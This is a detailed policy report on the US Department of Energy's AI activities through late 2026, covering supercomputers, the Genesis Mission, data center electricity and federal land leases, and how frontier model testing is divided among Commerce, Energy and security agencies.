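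Oak Ridge's Frontier became the first verified exascale computer in May 2022. It ran at 1.102 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second) on 21.1 megawatts, or about 19 megawatts per exaflop, which met the power target. The department's three exascale machines each cost roughly $500 million to $600 million on top of the project's budget, so the department spent about as much on preparing the technology and software as on the computers.

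The machines were hard to run and sometimes late. When Frontier was new, some part of it failed every few hours, so researchers running long calculations had to save their progress regularly. AI companies have the same problem when they train models on tens of thousands of chips. Argonne ordered its Aurora computer from Intel in 2015 for delivery in 2018, but Intel abandoned the planned chip and Aurora did not reach exascale until 2024. The department's other two machines used AMD chips, so Intel's problems did not delay them.

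American machines led the world supercomputer ranking until June 2026, when China's LineShine overtook Livermore's El Capitan, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026). LineShine was still first in November, at 2.198 exaflops, followed by El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, as Tom's Hardware reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. The ranking includes only machines whose owners submit results, so it leaves out most AI companies' data centers.

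### The Human Genome Project

The Energy Department's best precedent for a large scientific data project is the Human Genome Project. In 1984 the department sponsored a meeting in Utah on how to detect new mutations in the children of atomic bomb survivors, and the geneticists concluded that existing methods were not sensitive enough. Charles DeLisi, who ran the department's health research, decided that scientists should read the whole human genome, about three billion letters of DNA. He organized a workshop in 1986 and began funding the first work.

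Many biologists objected because they feared that one huge project would take money from small research grants. The geneticist David Botstein called it a program for unemployed bomb makers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) joined in 1988 and became the larger American sponsor. The project formally began in 1990 and finished in 2003. The department's laboratories sequenced three chromosomes, about a tenth of the genome.

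In 1996 the Human Genome Project's scientists agreed to publish new DNA sequences within a day, so anyone could use them. The sponsors also reserved 3% to 5% of their budgets for research on the project's ethical, legal and social effects. Public datasets can be useful in ways nobody planned. The Institute for Progress notes in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* that Brookhaven National Laboratory began the collection of protein structures that Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's developers shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024.

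### How a laboratory works with a company

Companies can apply to use the laboratories' computers and other equipment at what the department calls user facilities, and reviewers choose among the proposals. A team that publishes its results usually pays nothing, while a company that wants to keep its results secret pays the full cost. In November 2026 the department made Idaho National Laboratory's computing center, which specializes in nuclear energy, a user facility, according to The Vanguard USA's *INL Computing Facility Is First DOE-NE HPC User Facility*.

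A laboratory and a company can do joint research under a cooperative research and development agreement. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and inventions but cannot pay the company. The partners can keep the results confidential for up to five years.

The laboratories also buy computers together. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore combined their orders in the 2010s, which gave them more bargaining power and let them choose different designs to spread the risk. Companies have since begun to pay part of the cost in return for a share of the computing time. AMD helped pay for Lux, an AI computer that Oak Ridge opened in November 2026. About half of Lux's computing time will go to government research and the rest to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. The laboratory gets a machine sooner under this arrangement but has less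 control over how it is used.

### The Genesis Mission order

On November 24, 2025, President Trump ordered the department to lead the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI. The department's goal for the program is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), Trump gave the Secretary of Energy a series of deadlines:

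| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify available computers, storage and networks, including those of partner companies |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from outside the department |
| July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and factories that AI could direct |
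| August 21, 2026 | Try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026 | Report to the president on progress, and every year after that |

The platform, officially the American Science and Security Platform, is supposed to connect these resources. Suppose a chemist wants a battery material without cobalt. A model trained on earlier experiments suggests candidates, and a supercomputer simulates them. A robotic laboratory then makes the most promising ones and measures their properties. The model uses the measurements to suggest the next batch. An AI agent could run this whole cycle while the chemist checks the results.

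Two teams build most of the civilian part of the Genesis Mission. The American Science Cloud stores data and gives users access to computers, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) develops models and agents. They received $40 million and $30 million respectively from a first funding round of $320 million in December 2025, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* by the science policy reporter Clare Zhang (2025). Some of that money was for programs the Department of Energy had already planned.

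### What the department had delivered by late 2026

In December 2025, 24 organizations signed memorandums of understanding with the department, which typically express an intention to cooperate without being legally binding. Power Magazine's *DOE's 'Genesis Mission' Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity* lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among them. A related consortium had about 70 members a year later.

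In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission. They range from digitizing eight decades of nuclear research to making decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster, according to the slides in the department's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). The Institute for Progress thinks 26 is too many and points out that the Manhattan Project, to which Trump compared the mission, had one goal. It recommends choosing a few challenges with measurable results, such as halving the cost of running a reactor. That is good advice for a program with uncertain funding, though following it would disappoint some laboratories and the members of Congress who represent them.

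The Department of Energy chose the first 278 research teams for its Genesis Mission in July. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories lead 87, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Most are small teams with nine months to show that AI improves one piece of research. The largest project, at $60 million, aims to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply. In October the department announced 12 large awards, worth $159 million, and six more small ones, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department counts 297 projects in the mission's first year.

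The platform is less advanced. The department showed it in July, a month before the deadline, but in a recorded video rather than a live demonstration, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Users will be able to sign in once with their institution's account, choose among commercial AI models and connect them to laboratory data and simulations. In November Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, said preparing datasets for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort".

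It is too early to tell whether the mission has made science more productive, and the department may have trouble finding out. When Congress asked Gil in 2025 how he would judge success, he named the amount of computing power, the quality of the data, the models' ability to solve problems, and the number of scientists who use them. All of these could improve without leading to more discoveries. A better test would compare similar research teams with and without the platform, as evaluators do when they measure how much AI helps novices.

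The published totals also make the mission's funding look more secure than it is. The White House has announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, but these include datasets, research facilities and awards by agencies other than Energy. Companies have promised $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to models. Congress has provided much less money specifically for this work. A 2025 law gave the department $150 million for scientific AI and another $115 million for NNSA.

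For fiscal year 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing that would support the mission. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. A Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work, but Congress had not passed a final budget by late November. Gil has also denied reports that his office is diverting money from other research, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Biologists had similarly feared that the Human Genome Project would take money from other research.

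### The laboratories' computers and the companies' computers

Supercomputer rankings are a poor guide to AI capacity. They measure the speed of calculations on 64-bit numbers, which physicists need because small rounding errors can ruin a long simulation. AI models work well with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and AI chips are built for those. The table therefore gives the capacity of the laboratories' machines as equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, based on the manufacturers' peak speeds for 8-bit calculations.

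| Computer | Laboratory | Main processors | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Argonne | 63,744 | 54,000 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 44,544 | 44,000 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | about 4,030 | 10,000 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 37,632 | 7,000 |

Lux outperforms Frontier on this measure with about a ninth as many chips. The processor count and speed for Lux come from TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Together the four machines equal roughly 115,000 H100s.

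In November 2026 the two largest known AI data centers, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, together had the computing capacity of 2.12 million H100 chips. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* cites this figure from the research group Epoch AI. On average, each site had about nine times the combined capacity of the four government machines. The gap between a company and a laboratory is even wider, because large AI developers use several sites and the laboratories divide their machines among many research teams.

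The laboratories can still do useful work on large models, such as testing them, which takes far less computing than training them. If Livermore stopped all its weapons simulations, El Capitan could in principle perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, in a little over two months at 40% of full speed. But the government could not train its own competitor to the best commercial models on these machines without giving up most of their scientific work.

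Argonne wants to narrow the gap by building a center with 100,000 GPUs, for which Nvidia has agreed to supply chips. According to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026), the laboratory expects private investors to provide much of the money, including at least $6 billion in the first 18 months. In July, Argonne was still asking companies how they might take part. Even if the center opens as planned, commercial sites will probably have grown much larger by then.

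### Research on AI itself

Almost all of the Genesis Mission uses AI to study other subjects, such as fusion or water supplies. A much smaller group of laboratory researchers studies the weaknesses of AI itself. They work on reliability (whether a model is right under unfamiliar conditions), security (whether an attacker can manipulate it) and interpretability (how its internal calculations produce an answer).

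One Livermore study examined image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with pixel changes that a person hardly notices. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of different sizes on attacked images and measured how performance improved with more computing. Their best model classified 74% of attacked images correctly, three percentage points better than the previous record. The trend suggested that accuracy would level off at about 90% with further scaling. Human accuracy on the attacked images also seemed to level off near 90%, because some of the changes had made the image unrecognizable. Developers therefore can't expect more computing to solve the problem, and part of the remaining error comes from a flaw in the test, which includes these unrecognizable images.

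Livermore researchers also helped study how shrinking language models to run on cheaper hardware affects their behavior. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Junyuan Hong and colleagues compared three models before and after compression on eight measures, including privacy, fairness and resistance to attack. Storing each of a model's weights in 4 bits largely preserved its behavior, but using 3 bits or deleting half of the weights did serious damage. A safety test of the full model may therefore be a poor guide to how a heavily compressed copy behaves, and many people run open-weight models in compressed form.

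In *Memory Injections* (2023), Mansi Sakarvadia and colleagues from the University of Chicago and Argonne studied a reasoning failure in GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 can often complete a sentence about George Washington but fails when the sentence calls him "the first president of the United States", because it must first work out who that is. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on the two kinds of sentence, then inserted the missing name into the calculation at one layer. This raised the probability of the right answer by up to 424%. The study shows where this kind of reasoning broke down, but a person had to know the missing fact, and the method may not work on models thousands of times larger.

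The department also runs AI testbeds. Argonne's best-known testbed lets scientists try AI chips from companies such as Cerebras and SambaNova, so it mostly tests hardware rather than the safety of models. The free instructions that ModCon released in October 2026 are more relevant to safety. They help AI coding tools check software for safety problems and monitor agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). They are practical guides and do not report new findings.

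The department does not publish how much it spends on research into AI itself, but the share appears to be a few percent at most. Only one of the 21 topics in its 2026 call for proposals, cybersecurity for AI-driven research, is mainly about protecting AI systems. ModCon has about seven main teams. One works on safety and security, and another evaluates models. If the seven shared ModCon's $30 million equally, those two would have received under $9 million, less than 3% of the first $320 million. This estimate could be too low, because some scientific projects surely study their models' errors too.

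That is a small share for laboratories with a useful background in the subject. Their weapons scientists have spent more than 30 years deciding how far to trust simulations they cannot check with a full nuclear test, and AI researchers face a similar problem in deciding how far to trust models that behave well in tests. The Biden administration planned to make safe and trustworthy AI one of the main parts of FASST, an earlier program that never got past the planning stage. Trump's order sets no minimum for such research, whereas the sponsors of the Human Genome Project reserved money to study its social effects.

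### Theft, misuse and faulty experiments

A platform that connects the laboratories' data is also a better target for spies. Hackers stole personal records from Idaho National Laboratory in 2023 and used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to reach some NNSA systems in 2025, although the Department of Energy knew of no loss of classified information in the second breach. Because researchers sign in once for everything, a thief who steals one account may reach more than before. The department also has to rely partly on each partner institution to check users' identities.

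Two unclassified reports may together reveal something about a weapon that neither reveals alone, and a searchable archive of nuclear research would make such connections easier to find. A model trained on sensitive data can also repeat parts of it to users who are not allowed to see it.

Trump's order requires the department to follow the rules on classification, privacy, export controls and supply chain security. The secretary must set "uniform and stringent" rules for outsiders' access to data and models, and vet users to the highest standards. These requirements cover the main ways to steal information but leave the details to the department. In March 2026, four months after the order, a group of department experts was still working out the plan for cybersecurity and vetting users. That work became harder in June, when the department agreed to a $1 billion partnership with Japan to share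 information (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

The order is weaker on misuse because it does not require the department to test whether the mission's own models could help someone make a weapon. Most of them probably could not, but one of the October awards pays for better tools to design enzymes, and biological design tools can have harmful uses as well as medical ones. The department is also helping Arcee AI build an open-weight science model, Genesis-Science-1. Department staff will review laboratory data before Arcee can train on it, according to Arcee AI (2026). That review matters a great deal because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

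Automated experiments can also go wrong without an attacker. In 2023 scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. Outside chemists led by Josh Leeman rechecked the data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They thought the software had probably mistaken a known compound with a disordered structure for a new, ordered one in about two thirds of the claimed successes. The A-Lab team replied that it had aimed to show that a robot could make the predicted compounds, and accepted that a person could analyze the compounds better.

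A robotic laboratory can use its results to choose its next experiments, so one misread result may lead to many more errors. Trump's order asks the secretary to consider technical and operational standards for such laboratories, but does not require a person to confirm a result before the system acts on it. Some of the mission's projects include such checks anyway. Arcee plans to run its model's tools in isolated environments, record each step and have people approve decisions about safety and publication. Oak Ridge researchers used Google's AlphaEvolve to speed up programs on Frontier, and cut some work from months to days. They still have to test the AI's code thoroughly and have experts review it before using it in their research, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*.

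## Electricity and federal land for data centers

The largest commercial data centers use as much electricity as cities, and connecting one to the grid can take longer than building it. The Department of Energy has limited control over their electricity supply. State regulators and utilities decide which power plants to build and approve most connections for new customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) governs interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. Congress placed FERC inside the department in 1977 but made it independent, so the energy secretary cannot overrule its commissioners. The secretary can propose rules to FERC, order power plants to run in an emergency, lend money, and lease the department's land.

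### Demand and the risk of blackouts

A Harvard-led study in November 2026 estimated that 403 hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud and AI companies use, consumed about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. That is an average of 9.4 gigawatts, or roughly 2% of American electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all American data centers, including smaller sites, consumed 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and expected the total to reach 325 to 580 by 2028.

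The growth is uneven. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C., expects its peak demand to rise by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, including 30 gigawatts from data centers. Forecasts like this may be too high, because developers often apply to several utilities for a project they will build only once. But PJM is already short of generating capacity. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM failed to buy enough in its last two auctions to meet its reserve target.

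In July 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that annual hours of power shortages could grow from fewer than ten to more than 800 by 2030. It assumed that 104 gigawatts of coal, gas and other steady generation would retire and that data centers would add 50 gigawatts of demand. Even with no retirements, it expected those hours to increase 34-fold.

Critics objected that the department included only projects already well advanced, and so counted almost no new power plants after 2026. It also assumed that owners would close plants on schedule, although utilities that foresee a shortage often delay closures or build more plants. Its measure counts an hour with a tiny shortage the same as an hour with a huge one. The department acknowledged that regional operators and utilities could do more detailed engineering studies. The estimate is a poor forecast, but it is useful as a warning of what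 might happen if nobody responded to rising demand.

### The request for rules on large loads

Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act lets the energy secretary propose a rule to FERC and set a deadline for a decision. FERC must consider the proposal but can reject it. In 2017 Energy Secretary Rick Perry asked FERC to guarantee revenue for power plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, which would have helped coal and nuclear plants. The commissioners unanimously rejected the proposal.

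Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the same power on October 23, 2025. He asked FERC to standardize how customers that use 20 megawatts or more connect to the interstate transmission system, and asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over those connections, according to White & Case. His proposal included faster studies for data centers that agree to cut their use when power is short. It would also have made large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need.

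The hardest question was whether FERC had jurisdiction over how large data centers connect to the grid. FERC already regulates how power plants connect to interstate lines, and a large data center can strain the same lines. But a data center is also a retail customer, and the Federal Power Act leaves retail service to the states. A federal rule could therefore have taken decisions about local customers away from state regulators, many of whom objected.

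Wright wanted a final decision by April 30, 2026. Two weeks before that date, FERC promised in its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) to act by the end of June. On June 18 it chose a regional approach instead of Wright's national rule, ordering six grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. According to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026), Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed.

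All six operators have filed proposals, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The proposals differ on who pays for upgrades, when an operator may cut off a data center, and whether a project must bring its own power supply. States keep control of retail service, retail rates and the location of projects. PJM proposes to study new power plants together with customers of 50 megawatts or more in a single 12-month process, which it says would be twice as fast as the current one. It expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so the first applicants would probably get results in late 2028.

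The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive doubt that this approach will work. In Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*, a summary of their article, they argue that the grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested. They also expect developers to avoid the delays by building their own power plants off the grid or moving to regions with different rules. Wright got FERC to act within eight months, which is fast for electricity regulation, but the new rules still need FERC's approval.

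The department has little direct authority in other disputes. In September 2026, FERC found problems with PJM's plan for dividing the cost of buying 6.8 gigawatts of extra capacity. In response, the department filed a statement supporting FERC and urging PJM not to charge existing customers for new data centers. According to Howland, this was apparently the department's first such statement in at least five years. The department also cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by companies to shield households from these costs.

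PJM had also wanted to cut off large new users first in an emergency unless they had arranged extra power. FERC rejected that plan and let the states decide the order of cutoffs, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

### Emergency orders to keep plants running

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run or connect to the grid, but only in an emergency. An order can last up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it. Past secretaries mostly used this authority during wars, storms and sudden equipment failures. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, Wright used it to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers.

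He has used it much more often to stop old plants from closing. The department has issued more than 40 such orders and extensions since May 2025, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026). The best-known case is the 1,420-megawatt J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to retire it on May 31, 2025. Michigan regulators and MISO, the regional grid operator, had confirmed that the company had enough capacity to replace it.

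Days before the closure, Wright ordered the plant to stay available. The department argued that possible outages and the need to power data centers amounted to an emergency, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*. Wright has since renewed the order six times.

Complying had cost Consumers Energy $259 million by June 30, 2026, after deducting $239 million in market revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*. The revenue covered just under half of the plant's $498 million total cost, and the loss averaged about $656,000 a day from the planned retirement date. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that in November the company put its spending at more than $300 million. The company wants to recover the cost from customers in Michigan and ten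 other states.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups sued, and on September 11, 2026, three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously struck down the first Campbell order. They described section 202(c) as a "narrow, last-resort backstop" for dangers that need immediate action by the department. The department had not said where a summer shortage would occur, how bad it would be or how likely it was. It had also claimed that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, but the judges held that states and grid operators normally handle such long-term risks through planning.

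The judges wrote that intervention might have been appropriate if the department had identified a specific supply problem the state could not handle, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Court strikes down Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open*.

Wright issued the seventh order in mid-November, which runs until February 12, 2027. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* describes the move as defying the court. The ruling formally struck down only the first order, and the department now also cites evidence from a severe cold spell in early 2026. But the judges' reasoning applies to the new order too, unless that evidence points to a specific and immediate shortage. The department has asked the full court to rehear the case. A coalition of states led by West Virginia supports the request (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal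 Plant Order Ruling*), while Michigan and the environmental groups oppose it.

Wright says that keeping coal plants available has prevented blackouts, while his opponents say there is no evidence that Campbell was needed for that. Even if he wins in court, these orders are a poor way to supply AI companies, because they can keep old plants open but not create new capacity. The reliability case for keeping Campbell open was also weak. MISO's auction had bought enough capacity when Wright first intervened, and the recent auction shortages were in PJM.

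### Loans for power plants

The department can also lend money for power plants and transmission lines. In November 2025 it lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the plant's power for 20 years to match the electricity its data centers use. The reactor would add about 835 megawatts, so the loan does more to meet new demand than an order to keep a coal plant open. But Constellation had announced the restart more than a year before it received the loan, so the loan probably lowered the cost of a project that would have gone ahead anyway.

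### Data centers on Energy Department land

In April 2025 the Department of Energy invited ideas for data centers at 16 of its sites. In July it chose four to develop first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Progress has varied among the four sites.

Paducah is the furthest along of the four. The government built a plant there in the 1950s to enrich uranium for weapons and later for power stations, and closed it in 2013. In July 2026 the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run a privately funded $100 billion data center campus on the site. The campus would use up to 1.8 gigawatts. About 30% of the money would pay for construction and the rest for equipment such as servers and chips, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). Brookfield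 was still looking for companies to use the space.

Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* reports that the partners advertise up to 4.6 gigawatts of dedicated generation. That figure includes 2.6 gigawatts from batteries, which only store electricity. The gas plant would produce 2 gigawatts, just over what the campus needs at full use. If part of the plant broke down for more than a few hours, the campus would probably have to draw on the regional grid or use less electricity.

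State utility regulators must also approve the power supply agreement, even though the land is federal. The partners expect to finish construction in 2031 or 2032, and the department expects its cleanup of contamination elsewhere on the site to last until 2065.

In July 2026, the department chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, which once made plutonium and tritium for weapons. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department has stopped accepting the proposals it requested for Oak Ridge and has shifted its attention to Kentucky and Ohio. The department does not appear to have announced a lease for Idaho.

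The largest project is planned for another former enrichment plant, at Portsmouth, Ohio, which was not among the first four sites. A consortium led by the Japanese company SoftBank plans to build a 10-gigawatt data center there, with 9.2 gigawatts of new gas power. At full use, it would consume more electricity than the Harvard-led study estimated for all 403 hyperscale data centers.

Former enrichment plants are attractive sites because they used enormous amounts of electricity and still have transmission lines, roads and water supplies, but they rarely have enough generation nearby. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compared Energy and Defense Department sites and found that nearly all would need major new infrastructure to supply a one-gigawatt data center. That infrastructure could cost about as much as constructing the data center.

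### AI in grid operation

The department's cybersecurity office studies what could go wrong when utilities use AI to run the grid. Its budget was about $200 million around 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. The office conducts research, shares warnings and helps utilities recover from attacks, but the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes the binding security standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC approves them.

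In April 2024 the office published an assessment that Executive Order 14110 required. It grouped the risks into unintended failures, attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and tampering with the software that utilities buy. For example, a model that forecasts demand might underestimate how much power people will use in record cold if it was trained on data from mild winters. An attacker could cause a similar error by changing the sensor readings the model receives. In either case, a utility might have too few power plants ready.

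A person can catch such mistakes by checking the forecast before acting on it. Checking becomes harder as grid decisions speed up, and making them faster is one of the Genesis Mission's goals.

Data centers can also destabilize the grid by disconnecting all at once. In July 2024, about 60 of them in Northern Virginia switched to backup power after a fault on a transmission line. Demand suddenly fell by 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to cut generation to keep the system stable. PJM cited another incident, on July 22, 2026, when it asked FERC to approve rules to keep large computing sites connected through brief disturbances. FERC will decide on those rules, but the department's researchers can help determine what disturbances equipment can tolerate.

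### Security conditions in a lease

As a landlord, the department could set terms for AI developers that no regulator can currently impose. A lease could require a developer to vet its staff, protect model weights from theft, report break-ins and let CAISI or NNSA test its models before release. Congress would probably not need to pass a new law, because the developer would accept these terms in return for the site.

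In Executive Order 14141, signed in January 2025, President Biden told the Departments of Energy and Defense to lease federal land for frontier AI data centers. Developers would have had to follow security standards that covered model weights and help evaluate the national security risks of models they developed in those data centers. President Trump revoked the order that July but kept the plan to use federal land. He has dealt with data center security separately in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11.

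The department does not appear to have published any of these leases, and none is publicly known to set such conditions for AI developers. RAND recommends formal guidelines on who is responsible for security at these sites, who bears the financial risks, and who pays to dismantle the sites.

Lease conditions would have limits. At Paducah the department is dealing with Brookfield, which does not develop frontier models, so the terms would also have to bind the companies that rent its computers. A developer that disliked the terms could use a private site, as OpenAI and SpaceX already do. It could also train a model elsewhere and bring only the finished weights to the federal site, so a lease would need to cover models run there as well as those trained there. Evicting the tenant of a $100 billion project would be drastic, so the department would need smaller penalties for violations. The department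 has the most bargaining power before it signs a lease, so Savannah River, where it has only chosen a company to negotiate with, may be a good place to try such terms.

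## How responsibility is divided among Commerce, Energy and the security agencies

By late 2026, the developer of a new frontier model might deal with CAISI about biological weapons, NNSA about nuclear weapons and the National Security Agency (NSA) about hacking. President Biden put the civilian institute at NIST at the center of this work and told the other agencies to share their results with it. President Trump kept the institute but gave the main decision about cyber risk to NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department.

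### The division of 2024

On October 24, 2024, Biden set out his arrangement in a national security memorandum, a presidential instruction that can include classified parts. It made the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, the government's main point of contact for AI developers. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified testing of models before and after release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the risks of AI systems acting on their own. Biden assigned nuclear risk to Energy.

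Two agencies had 120 days to develop faster tests that could draw on classified information. NSA's AI Security Center would measure how much a model could speed up cyberattacks, and NNSA would examine nuclear and radiological risks. Energy was to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Agencies that tested models had to share their results with the institute, as far as classification rules allowed. The institute would tell the developer about serious findings, so a company would deal with one office even if three agencies had examined its model.

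The institute could not have run classified biological or chemical tests alone. The memorandum of understanding that Commerce and Energy signed in 2024 let it borrow scientists and facilities from Energy's laboratories. In November 2024, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests and red-team models together. The institute chaired the taskforce, but it could not order a much larger agency to lend it people.

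The 2024 memorandum matters less today, whatever its legal status, because NNSA and CAISI could both continue testing without it. NNSA controls access to Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. CAISI still convenes the taskforce and works under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and its own agreements with developers.

### What Executive Order 14409 assigns

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and warned that the model was skilled at finding software flaws, which led the White House to reconsider who should test such models. Officials who worried about national security argued with others who feared safety reviews would slow American companies, and the administration publicly reversed itself several times, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

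*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the Defense Department through NSA, and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for early access, and had to consult several officials, including the director of NIST on behalf of Commerce. The order does not name Energy, which can take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate".

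For a developer that takes part, the process has four steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.
2. The agencies assess the model with their classified tests, and the director of NSA decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
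4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early.

The wording of the second step is ambiguous. The order requires the agencies to determine the threshold for covering a model, and the director of NSA to make "such a determination". That could mean setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as both. Before deciding, the director must consult others in the Defense Department, as well as the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Commerce is not on that list, so NIST has a right to comment on the design of the tests but not on the decision.

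The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although many news reports described them as a review before public release. If a company gave the government a model on September 1, its partners could have it by October 1. The company could then release it to the public whenever it chose, since the order sets no date for public release and requires no approval.

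An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the cut to 30 a "game changer" because companies could fit the review into their other preparations. He added that the days include weekends (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026). Thirty days should be enough to run tests that the agencies have already prepared. CAISI finished its evaluation of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out.

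Trump also stated that the section on frontier models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers only limited protection, because it does not stop officials from using other laws as a basis for licensing, and the order's general provisions preserve every power that agencies already have by statute. Ten days later, Commerce used one of those powers to restrict Anthropic's models. A developer could not have sued to enforce the ban on licensing either, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

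Just Security points out that Trump could not have created a licensing system by executive order anyway, because he would have needed an existing statute or a new one, and he cited neither. The ban was therefore more a political promise to developers than a legal one.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, with help from the national cyber director, NSA and CISA. Its staff would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes. Treasury already oversees the protection of banks against cyberattacks, which helps explain why it leads. But it had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump gave NIST no role in the clearinghouse, although NIST runs the government's public database of software flaws.

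### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that the agencies had completed the framework by the deadline but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed companies the next day. The order had told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

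Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that three people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would get the details of the White House's AI framework. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

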